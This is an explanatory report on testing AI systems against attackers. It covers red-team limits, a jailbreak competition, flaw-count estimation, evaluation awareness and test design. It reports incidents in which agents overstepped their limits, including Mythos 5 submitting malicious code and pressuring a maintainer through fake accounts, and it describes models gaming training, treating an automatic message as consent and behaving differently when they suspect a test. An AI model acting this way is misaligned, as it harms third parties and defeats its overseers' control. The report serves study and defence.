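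Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose a criminal scans 10,000 companies, finds 100 with an obvious weakness, attacks only those and gets into 90. The criminal succeeded in 90% of the attacks but broke into only 0.9% of the companies scanned. An attacker like this could score poorly on a range built to resemble an average company, yet do very well in practice by avoiding such companies.

Failed attacks usually become public only when someone has a reason to disclose them. Anthropic reports that one criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. Anthropic was the target, so it had good reason to mention that its defences held.

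Each organisation also has only part of the record. Anthropic can see how people use its own models, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more skilled attackers may use other models to avoid being watched. A victim can see what happened on its network, but often can't tell whether an AI was responsible, or which one. A rise in reported AI attacks could therefore reflect more attacks, better detection or more willingness to disclose them.

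The Hugging Face intrusion has an unusually full record because two companies compared their evidence. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events without learning which model was behind them. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions, including failed attempts, but didn't connect them to the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. But the record covers only one intrusion, so it can't show how often agents like these would succeed at other companies.

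## Do red-team exercises find what real attackers find?

A criminal may try to get a chatbot's help with a cyberattack, or trick a company's AI booking agent into revealing another customer's data. Developers prepare for such attacks by using a *red team*, people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. Unlike most simulated customers, a red team tries to make the system fail. But it works by agreement with the system's owner, and the terms of that agreement affect what it finds.

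### The terms of an exercise

The owner and the red team agree in advance on what the team may attack, how long it has, what access it gets, what it must not do, and who decides whether an attack succeeded. Most of these terms restrict the team in ways that a real attacker isn't restricted. For example, an owner may forbid attacks on a supplier's software, but Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

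Red teams must also avoid doing damage and must report what they find. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an assessment in which the agency's red team found a leftover back door into the organisation's systems and reported it at once, whereas a criminal would have kept quiet and used it.

A real attacker can also wait for months, while most red teams have a deadline. The time red teams spend is also hard to measure. Anthropic once offered rewards for *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to help with things its safeguards should block, and received 113 reports. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated participants' hours from their activity and a survey, in which people may have overstated how long they worked.

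A red team can be weaker or stronger than a real attacker, depending on its access. A team that can only type messages into a chatbot knows less than a former employee would. But the system's owner can give the team passwords, design documents or a copy of the model's internal workings, which few outsiders have. Flaws the team finds with this help are real, but an outsider might take much longer to find them.

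*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) says that an automated exercise typically uses one model to attack a target and another to judge the results. The judge can count many failed attacks as successes. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), annotators agreed with only about 60% of the judge's verdicts that an attack had worked. The judge had put the average success rate against twelve models at 46% to 51%. Removing the false positives would lower that to roughly 30%.

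Companies may also have a reason not to search thoroughly for failures. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, warns against rewarding the companies that report the fewest failures. A company can report few failures by hiring a weak red team for a short time.

### Two organisations, one red team

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two exercises it had run at the same time, one at a government organisation and one at a water utility. Neither target was an AI system, but the exercises are useful to compare because their methods were nearly identical, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). Much of the difference in results therefore probably came from the defenders.

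*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the red team used deceptive emails to get into several workstations at the government organisation, then reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. The security staff received alerts but didn't respond. Thousands of false alarms had buried the real ones, and some of the real ones were rated only low or medium severity. The red team knew this because it was reading the security staff's email.

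At the water utility, three people clicked a malicious link. The security staff cut off their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. If the exercise had ended there, the utility would have had an excellent result but learned little about the rest of its network.

Instead, a few employees who knew about the exercise gave the red team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the break-in. The team then reached sensitive business systems, cloud services and a computer on the edge of the network that controls the utility's equipment, where the defenders detected the team again and cut it off. The utility shared several weaknesses with the government organisation. For example, neither had a process for cancelling stolen access tokens, the digital passes that keep a user logged in.

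Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, accurately reports that the team gained full control of both organisations' domains, the systems that manage user accounts. But this makes the two results look more similar than they were, because at the utility the team needed help from insiders after defenders had shut it out. This help made the exercise a less realistic test of whether an attacker would get in, but more useful for finding out what an attacker could do once inside.

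Two organisations are too few to show how common either outcome is. But the same problem arises when a red team attacks an AI model. Testing the model alone doesn't show whether the company's staff would notice a customer making hundreds of suspicious requests and close the account. If the team tests with that monitoring in place, good monitoring may hide weaknesses in the model.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

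The easiest way to test a safeguard is to run a fixed list of known attacks against it. Everyone can use the same list, so testers can repeat and compare results. But the listed attacks were usually designed for older systems, and a developer can block every one of them without fixing the underlying weakness.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them. A fixed list of attacks resembles an inert target, because the attacks don't change when the defence does.

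A repair that stops one attack can also leave software open to another. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on repairing flaws in software that wasn't public. After a repair had stopped the original attack, the researchers checked whether another attack would work, and one did in 92 of 524 test intervals (about 18%). A test that only repeated the original attack would have passed all of those repairs. The intervals weren't independent, so the true rate is less certain than 524 tests would suggest.

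Retraining a model can also make a list of successful attacks less informative. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that models trained in the same way can have different weaknesses. Two versions of a model could each be vulnerable to 10 of 100 attacks, but not the same 10. Their scores would be identical, but blocking the attacks that work on the first version may do nothing to protect the second.

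### A competition with 1.8 million attacks

A public competition can bring in far more attackers than a company could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents based on 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios, such as an assistant with access to medical records, had a rule the agent was supposed to follow. The agents were anonymous and their tools were simulated, so a successful attack harmed nobody.

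Participants could see at once whether an attack had worked, then change it and try again. An automated system judged each attempt first, and experts from AISI could review appeals. Prizes totalling $171,800 rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being first to break an agent.

The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them (about 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers' own measure, successes per user session, averaged 12.7%. Every model also broke its rules repeatedly for every type of behaviour the organisers targeted, so the success rate across models and types of behaviour was 100%. The 100% figure is relevant to a company that wants to know whether a determined attacker will eventually succeed, though the 3.4% is more relevant if the company closes accounts after one or two suspicious requests.

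The 62,000 successes involved a smaller number of different flaws, because many attacks worked in several scenarios with only small changes. Prizes for the number of successes gave people a reason to reuse whatever worked, and someone who spent the month looking for one rare and serious flaw might have won less. A criminal could have the opposite incentive, because one theft of valuable data may be worth more than the whole prize fund.

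Timing also matters when comparing models in the competition. OpenAI's o3 joined late, and the organisers note that this may have raised the success rate of attacks against it. By then, participants had probably worked out which attacks were worth trying.

The organisers then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a fixed test and ran it on 19 models. Most agents broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, including agents based on models that hadn't been in the competition. A fixed test can therefore expose weaknesses, but passing it is poor evidence that a system is secure. The organisers planned to keep the test's leaderboard private and add attacks from later competitions, which should make it harder for developers to prepare for specific attacks.

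### What turned up after release

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, underwent unusually thorough red-teaming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of the cyber abilities the safeguards are meant to block.

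Days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model, and Anthropic shut it off for everyone. The company understood that the reason was a newly reported jailbreak. After reviewing a demonstration, it said the method had uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If Anthropic's account is right, the jailbreak that led to the shutdown was a narrow one, and the red team's result about universal jailbreaks still stands.

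The security company 0DIN says that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. This is a vendor's own count, and it gives a jailbreak that produces one mildly forbidden answer the same weight as one that helps with a serious attack. Outsiders can't tell how many of the eleven the red teams missed without a list of what those teams had found. Anthropic may have known about some and judged them tolerable.

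People also disagree about whether a given jailbreak worked. Kovacs, of SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined one researcher's public claim of a jailbreak and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic and the researcher each had an interest in their own account being accepted.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made a more systematic comparison for misbehaviour in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They measured how often it misbehaved, for example by deceiving the user about its tools, and compared this with the rate after release.

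They also tried predicting from a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which is similar to a fixed attack list. The table covers kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new model's release.

| Method | Correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall |
|---|---|
| Replaying ordinary conversations | 12 of 13 |
| Prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them | 7 of 13 |

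The difficult prompts were about as accurate as a coin toss, although 13 cases are too few for a precise estimate. They may still be good at finding flaws, which is what red teams mostly use them for.

For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations predicted behavior no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", a way a model games its training. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, not to changes in what users asked. Neither method tests how well red teams predict deliberate attacks, because few ordinary users spend weeks trying to defeat a safeguard.

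### Estimating what everyone missed

If two red teams test the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws neither team found. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the size of wild animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If the second team's findings are a fair sample of all the flaws, the first team found 40% of those as well, so the total is

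$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Together the teams know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, which leaves about 42 undiscovered out of an estimated 100. The estimated total is sensitive to luck. It would be 133 if the teams had 9 flaws in common, and 80 if they had 15.

A bigger problem is that red teams often read the same research, use the same tools and try the same kinds of attack first, so they tend to find the same flaws. The larger overlap makes the estimate of total flaws too low. If the two teams had found 20 of the same flaws, the formula would give a total of only 60, and the owner might think that 10 remained.

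The estimate can be too low even if the teams work independently, because some flaws are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are really 200 flaws, of which 40 are obvious and 160 are subtle:

| | Obvious flaws (40) | Subtle flaws (160) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Second team | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Expected in common | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

The teams report the same numbers as before, so the formula again gives 100, half the true total. If there were another 300 flaws that appear only in a language neither team speaks, the estimate would still be 100. If the teams instead divide the work between them, they will find few of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too high.

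Evidence from ordinary software suggests that familiar methods can miss many flaws. Project Glasswing gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own products. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that the number of flaws found by a company's own staff and published by the company rose from about 4 a month to 32 on average. The number of flaws in these companies' products found only by people without a credited discovery in 2024 quadrupled, while the number with at least one previously credited finder doubled. The new finders may have noticed things that established researchers overlooked, or they may have had better tools and more time.

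It is also harder to tell whether two findings about an AI model are the same, because two differently worded requests may exploit one weakness or two. If the teams count every wording separately, their findings will have almost no overlap and the estimate will be very large.

### When a red team finds nothing

Capture-recapture can't give an estimate if neither team finds anything, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The rule of three doesn't help much either, because it assumes independent trials. An attacker learns from each failure, and a method that first works on the thousandth attempt may work every time after that. Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak therefore don't give an upper limit on how often one will work.

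A clean result shows that a particular team didn't find a way through with the time and access it had. It is more informative if that team has broken similar systems. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to estimate what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

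FAR.AI broke two models, which makes it less likely that the other two resisted its attacks only because the testers were incompetent. This is good evidence that those two were harder to break with the methods FAR.AI used. But the cost of breaking a model depends on the cheapest method anyone knows, so someone who discovers a cheaper one could still break Fable 5 for less than $300.

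## Does an AI behave the same when it believes its target is staged?

Unlike a car's software, a language model can notice odd details in its surroundings and infer that it is being tested. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. If the model then behaves differently, its test results may not predict how it behaves in the real world. The opposite problem appeared in July 2026, when an AI agent treated real people as part of an exercise.

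### Ten runs that reached real people

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges in which AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with seven models. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and given the models internet access to download tools. In 10 runs, agents used that access to take unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

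In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, which is called a *supply-chain attack*. It submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project, then used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

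Agents went out of bounds partly because a mistake in the test's instructions led them, in some runs, to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. But they also did so in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, or 3%. Both rates are rough, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

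Other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models broke into real systems during cyber tests, after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly offline exercise to the internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also cites an incident Meta disclosed, which involved an outside company's cyber test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model. Google has said that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

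### Replaying the attack with more evidence

If Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer only because it believed they were simulated, then evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested this by replaying the run.

When an agent works for many hours, its record grows too long to process at once, so its software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that wrongly described the maintainer as simulated. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet.

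In some runs with each edited summary, they let the model carry on with its task while another language model invented the responses to its commands, so nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules. Each model carried on with the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

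With about four added statements, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. But it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 statements. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

These figures don't measure how often Mythos 5 would start an attack, since it was resuming the work of an agent that had already committed to one. The researchers also counted preparing a further attack as continuing. The gap between its answers and its actions is more informative, because both were responses to the same summary.

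Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behavior depended on the question. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Asking a model what would be harmful is therefore a poor way to find out how it will act.

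Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it identified the simulation too often. In a related test, its output described the responses to its commands as fabricated in 89% of runs. The replay was meant to test how a model acts once it has evidence that its target is real, so it couldn't show much about a model that had correctly identified the target as simulated.

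### Is the belief a cause or an excuse?

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents in July, it said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September because it decided it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

One reason was an experiment based on the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without what had led up to them. These copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system. Since the outputs were the same, the difference probably came from the task the original agent was trying to finish.

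Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar bias in their replay. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects also contain one. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, so the person standing in the way must be part of it. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", though they concede that their evidence about its cause in training is indirect.

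Clear limits on the task had much more effect than evidence about the target. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, but assumed it had permission to attack. Anthropic replayed the decision with different information added. A record showing that the company was years old only reduced how often the model engaged with the company's systems from 69% to 67%. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

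The same thing happened with GPT-6 Astra when Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues tested it for AISI in simulated hacking challenges (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). They added one line to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope.

| Model and test | Without an explicit limit | With an explicit limit |
|---|---|---|
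| Mythos 5, replay of AISI's incident | Continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs | 3 of 25 |
| Opus 4.7, replay of Anthropic's incident | Engaged with the real company in 69% of runs | 23% after a notice, 0% after an operator's note |
| GPT-6 Astra, ten simulated scenarios | Tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs | 4 of 49 |

The rows measure different things, and the figures for Opus 4.7 include cases where it only read the company's pages. But all three models responded strongly to being told what they weren't allowed to do. Evidence that the target was real also had an effect in replays of Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, where the model stopped once the evidence was unambiguous that it was on the real internet.

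Predicting real-world behavior depends heavily on whether a model attacks because it believes its target is simulated or only uses that belief as an excuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attacks in 40% of runs where it calls its target simulated and 5% of runs where it calls the target real. If it calls the target simulated in 80% of test runs, it will attack in 33% of them. If it calls the target simulated in only 1% of real work, the reweighting formula predicts an attack rate of about 5% there.

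That prediction holds only if the model bases its belief on the evidence and then acts on that belief. If it instead concludes that a target is simulated whenever an attack is the only way left to finish its task, it will conclude the same about real targets. Its attack rate on real tasks of that kind could then be close to 33%. The replays suggest that Mythos 5 is closer to the second case.

### Eight models in 100 scenarios

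One incident can't show how common this behaviour is, so AISI built 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a hacking challenge, a summary of many failed attempts and what appeared to be open internet access. A second model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the rest of the world, including websites and software maintainers. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

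| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tools' responses were fabricated | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
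| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or against the rules, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might have attacked. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it ran out of room for reasoning before the test ended.

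Two of these models also appear in the original incident, which allows a rough check of the simulation against the live internet:

| Model | Live runs with any unsanctioned action | Simulated runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 7% |

The simulation ranked the two models correctly but gave much higher rates, even though it counted only the most serious behaviour. The higher rates are unsurprising because every simulated scenario began after a long series of failures, when a model has most reason to look for another way in. The correct ranking doesn't count as a successful forecast, because AISI wrote the scenarios after the incident and modelled them on it.

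A model can suspect two different things about a test, and they bias the results in opposite directions. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may attack more readily, and the test will overstate how often it would attack real people. If it thinks someone is testing its conduct, it may hold back, and the test will understate the danger.

GPT-6 Astra's high score may partly reflect the first of these biases. Souly and colleagues found that it sometimes justified an attack by saying that the target was simulated. This was true, and the model spotted real errors in the simulation, but some of its evidence was wrong. For example, it once called a string synthetic because it had 63 characters, when it had 64. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues therefore still consider the behaviour a serious failure, and they note that the attacks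 broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

The staging may have raised Astra's score in another way. In the ten scenarios that had provoked it most in early testing, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The software always replied with the same automatic message, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. In an office, someone might have said no. When nobody in a test can refuse, a model gets no credit for asking. But an agent that mistakes an automatic message for consent would also be dangerous wherever people leave it to work alone.

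### Did newer models improve or notice the test?

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better in AISI's scenarios. They also raised the possibility much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend and stays within its limits. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real and how much came from suspicion of a test. They think such suspicion probably also explains part of Opus 5.5's good record in the replay.

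Counting the suspicions a model writes down may also miss some that it doesn't. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, it identified it as a test of alignment 45% of the time. It may have suspected this during the test without writing it down, or the question may have given it the idea. So a transcript that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model thought the situation was real.

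XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between AISI, which points to awareness, and Anthropic, which points to better training. Anthropic has some direct evidence for its view. Its alignment training includes deliberately impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake.

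Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version that started from the same half-trained model but received more alignment training. A grading model scored both for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. The version with more alignment training averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

The comparison is good evidence that the training changed behaviour in these scenarios, because the two versions had the same starting point. It doesn't settle the dispute, though, because the training tasks resemble the test scenarios. Both present the model with an obstacle it shouldn't get round, so the training may have taught it to recognise such situations as well as to behave better in them.

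Anthropic also gave newer models the records of its real incidents and let them take the next step. One set of replays started at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to uploading the malicious package. Mythos 5 itself declined to continue in about 23% of these replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. In replays of a different incident, though, Opus 5 almost never declined. The replays are weak evidence of how the newer models would act from the start, because they covered only one step and the newer models were reacting to another model's decisions.

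Rates of harmful behaviour in simulations also vary greatly depending on who builds them. In Anthropic's simulated version of these hacking challenges, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models attempted the final stage of an attack in at most 1% of runs. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, such as faking an identity, and the model running its simulation tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did worst by a wide margin in both tests, but neither test's rates should be expected in ordinary use.

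In Anthropic's version, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This offers limited reassurance, because a model that is harmless only when it recognises a real environment could do harm if it mistakes one for a simulation, which is the mistake Mythos 5 made.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Some researchers doubt that such tests tell us much about a model's real tendencies. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming AI with 1970s studies that tried to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their subjects and relied too heavily on anecdotes, and that AI researchers risk doing the same. A scenario written to tempt a model may show only that a clever writer can get a strange response.

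Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model suspects it is in one. Their main reason is that models also mistake the real world for a simulation. Besides the recent incidents, they cite a figure from OpenAI, whose models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use. If an agent sometimes mistakes real work for a simulation, the way it behaves in simulations can affect real people.

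This is a strong answer to anyone who dismisses a bad result because the model knew that nobody would get hurt. It does less to address the worry that the scenarios are contrived, because it doesn't show how often the tempting situation arises. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access. They involved six runs, or roughly one in 23,500, while Anthropic's simulated version of the same situation produced severe harm in most of Mythos 5's runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the records cover many models and most of the tests probably offered neither an open route to the internet nor an impossible task. Anyone who wanted to turn the simulated rate into a forecast would first need to measure this difference in circumstances.

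Real incidents sometimes resemble staged ones. Anthropic introduces its 2026 simulations of misbehaving agents with a real case in which an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published an article personally attacking the maintainer to pressure them into accepting it. This case shows that agents can behave this way outside a laboratory, but like other incident reports, it doesn't show how often they do.

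Staged tests have also missed behaviour that later appeared in real use. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in its incidents. It had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The company held a 24-hour review of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, before letting its own staff use it widely as an agent, but long tasks on a live network are hard to reproduce in a day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after this review, in monitored use inside the company.

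For the same reason, a clean result in a contrived test deserves as much caution as a bad one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. This is some evidence against a strong tendency to sabotage such work, but it doesn't rule out sabotage in a situation the testers didn't think of, or by a model that recognised the test.

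### Tests built from real usage

Testers can avoid some of these problems by starting with real user requests. The conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed came from real ChatGPT users, so nobody had written them to tempt the model. OpenAI has since built a similar simulation from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because testers have to simulate every file and website the agent touches, and mistakes may reveal that the setting is simulated.

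Models can rank differently on safety in broad tests than in contrived ones. OpenAI concluded from its evaluations that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but AISI found Astra several times more likely to attempt a supply-chain attack. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation with 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 serious flags (about 6 per 10,000 tasks) and Sol received 73 (about 13 per 10,000). Astra's flagged actions included using a service's login details to read private messages and altering a script to get past a safeguard.

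Both rankings could be correct, because the tests cover different situations. Suppose Astra misbehaves in 32% of nearly impossible hacking tasks and 0.06% of other tasks, while Sol misbehaves in 7% and 0.13% respectively. Astra then misbehaves less often overall if such hacking tasks make up less than about 0.3% of the work, and more often if they make up more. This is only an illustration, since the two tests count different kinds of misbehaviour, but it shows how a very small change in the mix of tasks can reverse the ranking.

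A test built from ordinary usage gives better evidence of how a model typically behaves, but it includes few of the situations in which the recent incidents happened. A company whose staff use an agent for routine programming can reasonably rely on such a test. AISI's scenarios are closer to the work of an organisation that leaves agents alone for days with a hacking task they may not be able to solve, even though the agents may recognise the scenarios as staged.

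## How should tests be designed for hostile deployment?

A company that lets an AI agent issue refunds can expect some customers to lie to the agent. Before release, the company needs to estimate how much those lies will cost. It can't get that estimate from tests with honest simulated customers, or from a red team that reports only that it managed to trick the agent.

Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 conversations a month for an online shop. At first, 1% of conversations are hostile, meaning the customer wants a refund they aren't owed, and 20% of those succeed. The agent issues 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 20 wrongful refunds a month. Then somebody posts a working trick online. Without any change to the agent, hostile conversations rise to 10% of the total and 60% of them succeed, so it now issues 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 600 wrongful refunds a month.

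| Wrongful refunds a month | 20% of hostile conversations succeed | 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of conversations are hostile | 20 | 60 |
| 10% are hostile | 200 | 600 |

Testers can attack the agent themselves to estimate how often attacks succeed, but they can't measure how many customers will turn hostile, because that depends on what people learn after release.

### A claim, a list and one change at a time

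Testers should first state a claim about deployment that could turn out to be false. For example, they could claim that this version of the agent, under the current refund policy, will issue no more than 50 wrongful refunds in any of its first six months, at about 10,000 conversations a month. Testers then know to count wrongful refunds, and the company can later check the claim against its records. "The agent resists fraud" is too vague to check this way.

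The testers then list how real customers differ from the simulated ones, and guess how much each difference could change the count.

| Simulated customers | Real customers | Possible effect on wrongful refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth about their orders | Some lie | Large |
| Have one conversation each | Can return with a new story | Large |
| Never talk to each other | Can share a trick that works | Large |
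| Have complete order records | Some have missing delivery records | Moderate, since the agent can't check their stories |
| Are polite and give full details | Get annoyed and leave things out | Probably small |

Lying comes first on the list because returning with a new story or sharing a trick only matters if some customers are dishonest. The testers should vary honesty and keep the model, tools, policy and order records the same. If they also switched to messier records, they couldn't tell which change had caused the extra refunds. Fifty attempts under each condition would be enough to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 60% one, since the 95% confidence intervals would be about 10–34% and 45–74%.

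After that, testers should combine the largest differences, which can reinforce each other. A liar with a 20% chance of success in each conversation has a 67% chance of getting at least one refund in five independent conversations. A test that gives each liar one conversation would measure only the 20% chance.

### What to score besides success

An agent that refused every refund would never issue a wrongful one, so the testers also need to count the honest customers it turns away. They should record how much money each successful attack obtained, how long it took to discover, and how long it takes someone else to copy. Few people will spend ten hours looking for a trick that earns $50, but many more may try it if they can copy it in five minutes.

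Tests should score alarms separately. Suppose the company adds software that flags 80% of hostile conversations and 2% of honest ones, and its staff can check 300 flagged conversations a month. At first the software flags 80 hostile conversations and 198 honest ones, and the staff can check them all. After the trick spreads, it flags 800 hostile conversations and 180 honest ones. The staff can now check fewer than a third of these, so they catch about 24% of hostile conversations instead of 80%. The software is as accurate as before, so a test that measured only its accuracy would not reveal the staff shortage.

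### Let the attackers learn

One round of attacks estimates how the agent performs against people who have just met it, and more rounds can estimate how it performs later. In the first round, the attackers know only what an ordinary customer would know. Before the second, they read the records of the first and share what they learned. In the third, people who have never used the agent receive a short description of the best trick. Their success rate is the best available estimate of the 60%, because most people who use a shared trick won't have invented it.

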